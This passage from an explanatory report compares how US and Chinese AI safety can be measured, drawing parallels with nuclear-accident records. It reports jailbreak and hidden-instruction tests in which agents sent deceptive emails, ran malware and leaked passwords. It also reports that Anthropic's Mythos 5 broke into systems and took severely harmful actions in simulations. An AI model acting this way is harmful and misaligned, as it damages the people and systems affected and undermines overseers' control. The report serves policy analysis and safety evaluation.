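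The law also applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model, the basis of R1, imply about 3 × 10²⁴, roughly a thirtieth of that threshold. The European rules for the most powerful models normally start at 10²⁵, which is also above V3's total. Newer Chinese models may exceed one or both thresholds, but the rules were aimed mainly at the largest American systems. No Chinese company was among the first to sign the European code that sets the deadlines.

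China's deadlines are much shorter. Since November 2025, ordinary network operators have had four hours to report a "relatively major" cybersecurity incident, such as a leak of personal data on more than a million people. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. A 2023 rule also requires providers of generative AI to correct and report illegal output. These duties cover security and content, so they might not cover a test in which an agent misbehaved without doing much damage.

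Chinese officials could still know more about incidents at Chinese companies than American officials know about incidents at American ones. Officials may know about incidents that are missing from the public record, as Soviet officials did with criticality accidents.

### Protection for whistleblowers

California's law also bars frontier developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. Like the American military whistleblower law of 1988, it does not protect people who go to a journalist. It leaves out many employees who might notice an incident but do not work on risk.

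The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the European Commission opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. In 2019, China's State Council called for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations to the authorities, but an employee who published internal documents abroad could violate laws on trade secrets or state secrets.

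Employees who want to tell the public about an incident therefore risk much less at an American developer than at a Chinese one, though they still face some risk. Silence from a Chinese company's employees is thus weaker evidence of safety than silence from an American company's employees.

### Incident databases

Several public databases count AI incidents, and researchers often use their totals to show trends. The AI Incident Database, run by an American non-profit organisation, relies on people to submit news reports, which its editors check. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor that finds incidents automatically in the news. It started with articles in English.

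Both methods capture more incidents from countries where journalists report freely and in English. A chatbot failure in California may produce dozens of articles that an editor in the United States can read, while a similar failure in Chengdu may produce a few posts in Chinese, which a platform might delete. Databases of terrorist attacks have the same bias. A low Chinese total in these collections is therefore very weak evidence about the safety of Chinese AI.

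The choice of source can also reverse the ranking. The Chinese regulator's figure of 3,500 products comes from officials enforcing rules on content and registration, while the database's 233 incidents come from news editors around the world. Comparing them directly could make AI in China seem far more dangerous, although they count different things. The databases also depend on publicity, so they could not have included Anthropic's break-ins before 30 July 2026, when almost nobody knew about them.

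### The same tests on models from both countries

Testers can avoid much of this problem by giving the same tasks to models from both countries. They then know how many times they tried to make each model fail, and they record every failure themselves. In the terms used for nuclear accidents, exposure is equal and the recording probability is close to 1 for both sides. No comparison for nuclear weapons is as well matched.

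The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, did this with DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 sets of tests. Two of the results bear directly on safety:

- The testers used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, and the American models answered 8 percent.
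- The testers also hid malicious instructions in material that an agent would read while doing a harmless task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow them. In the simulations they sent deceptive emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

According to CAISI, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. A difference between 94 and 8 percent is too large to attribute to chance or small design choices. It is stronger evidence of a real difference in safety than any count of incidents, at least for these models and this kind of misuse.

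CAISI's tests have limits, however. The government had told the agency to evaluate Chinese models as part of a plan for winning the competition in AI, so it was not a neutral party. Testing a downloaded model also leaves out the filters that DeepSeek uses in its own service, although many businesses would run the model without them. Finally, the tests measured how models respond to people trying to misuse or trick them, not how often an agent does damage on its own initiative, as Claude did in 2026.

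In July 2026 CAISI and the UK institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a complete working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while leading American models, which the assessment did not name, averaged 76.2 percent.

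This measures a model's ability rather than its developer's care. A model that is bad at hacking is less likely to break into a real company by accident, however carelessly its developer tests it. Some of the difference in published break-ins could therefore come from differences in the models' abilities. Flying without nuclear weapons similarly protected Soviet bombers from nuclear accidents. Chinese developers will lose some of this protection as their models improve.

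### Indices of safety and transparency

Several organisations grade AI companies. Readers often take the grades as measures of safety, but many of them mainly reward companies for publishing information.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, is designed to measure only disclosure. It scores companies on whether they have published each of 100 items, such as the sources of their training data or the way they monitor use. In the December 2025 edition, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Among American companies, IBM scored 95, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 14. The scores vary much more among the American companies than between DeepSeek and OpenAI.

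The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade each company in six areas, mostly from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In July 2025, Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), failed. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and the three Chinese companies received a D or D minus.

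The institute warned in July that its index rewards voluntary rules and information sharing, which are less common in Chinese business. It said Chinese companies rely less on voluntary rules because the state already regulates them. Information sharing is one of the index's six areas, and most of the others also depend on what a company has made public. The two Chinese companies' rise from an F in less than six months could reflect new information or different indicators as much as safer models.

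| Measure | American result | Chinese result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI jailbreak test, 2025 | 8 percent of malicious requests answered | 94 percent (DeepSeek R1-0528) | Safety against misuse |
| Kimi K3 assessment, 2026 | 76.2 percent on average | 32.2 percent | Hacking ability |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | C+ to D range | D range | Safety practices, mostly as published |
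| Transparency Index, December 2025 | 14 to 95 | 26 and 32 | Disclosure |

Only the first row is direct evidence about safety, and it covers one year and one kind of danger. Averaging all four rows into a single national score would mix the models' safety with their capability and how much their developers write about them.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nobody outside the Soviet Union could test a Soviet warhead. Many Chinese AI developers, however, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run and test the models without the developer's permission. American companies have released open-weight models too, but most of their strongest models run only on computers the companies control. Outsiders can therefore often inspect Chinese models more easily than American ones, which reverses the usual roles.

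Open weights make it easier to test a model but harder to know how people use it. A company that runs a model itself can record how many people use it and what goes wrong. Once people have copied an open-weight model, its developer cannot see most of that. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint congressional report that Chinese models were already common across the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track. The total amount of use is therefore unknown, and a developer may never hear about an accident on someone else's computer.

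The committee also warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may not reveal. This is true of any test, because a model might behave badly only in situations nobody thought to try. Anthropic's own pre-release tests, for example, missed problems with Mythos 5. The committee wrote its report to recommend policies against dependence on Chinese technology, and part of its evidence is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot fully check its case.

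American companies keep much from the public. The third of Anthropic's July incidents involved an internal research model that the company did not plan to release, so outsiders could not have tested it without Anthropic's help. Companies also use their newest models internally before the public can try them. California requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are not public. Any comparison based on released models could miss the most capable American systems.

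Investigators can also rerun AI incidents much more easily than nuclear accidents. They could not repeat the Goldsboro bomber crash with one switch in a different position. Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 from the middle of the PyPI incident, change the evidence it saw and observe what it did next. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time.

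The company was cautious about these rates because the models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation. The method could still help compare the two countries. Anyone could run similar exercises on an open-weight Chinese model and publish the result, whether or not its developer has ever reported an incident. Doing the same for an unreleased American model would require access that only its developer can give.

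Finally, most AI developers are companies, not branches of an armed force. They compete for customers and staff, and may disclose an incident to look responsible, to limit the damage before a journalist finds out, or to support a policy they want. Anthropic linked its reports to its case for slowing down AI development across the industry. A disclosure can be accurate and still serve such a purpose. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy that the 12th Main Directorate lacked, such as keeping customers and avoiding lawsuits.

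Outside evaluators reduce this problem, but they often depend on the company for access. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. It gave METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. No foreign specialist has had nearly as much access to the files of the Soviet weapon handlers. But Anthropic could have refused to give METR this access, and a Chinese company could also refuse an outside evaluator.

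### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The announcement came around the time of a summit in Washington between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, but the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

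*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical descriptions of the channel from the two governments. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government wrote "AI incidents". Both also announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

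Neither statement defines an incident or specifies who must report one, how soon, or whether the other side may ask questions, and neither mentions publication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, called China's one-page account of the summit "light on details". The channel therefore has no known specific requirements. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that he gave no details.

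An earlier nuclear agreement was more specific. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. That threshold was so high that it probably would not have covered the warhead that fell into the bay at Vilyuchinsk, or most of the 32 accidents on the American list. The notices were also meant for the other government, not the public.

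The AI channel could be useful in the same way if, for example, an AI agent from one country attacked a power company in the other and both governments needed to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. To allow comparisons of American and Chinese developers' safety, it would also need a shared definition of an incident, reports on smaller failures and an estimate of how much each side uses its models.
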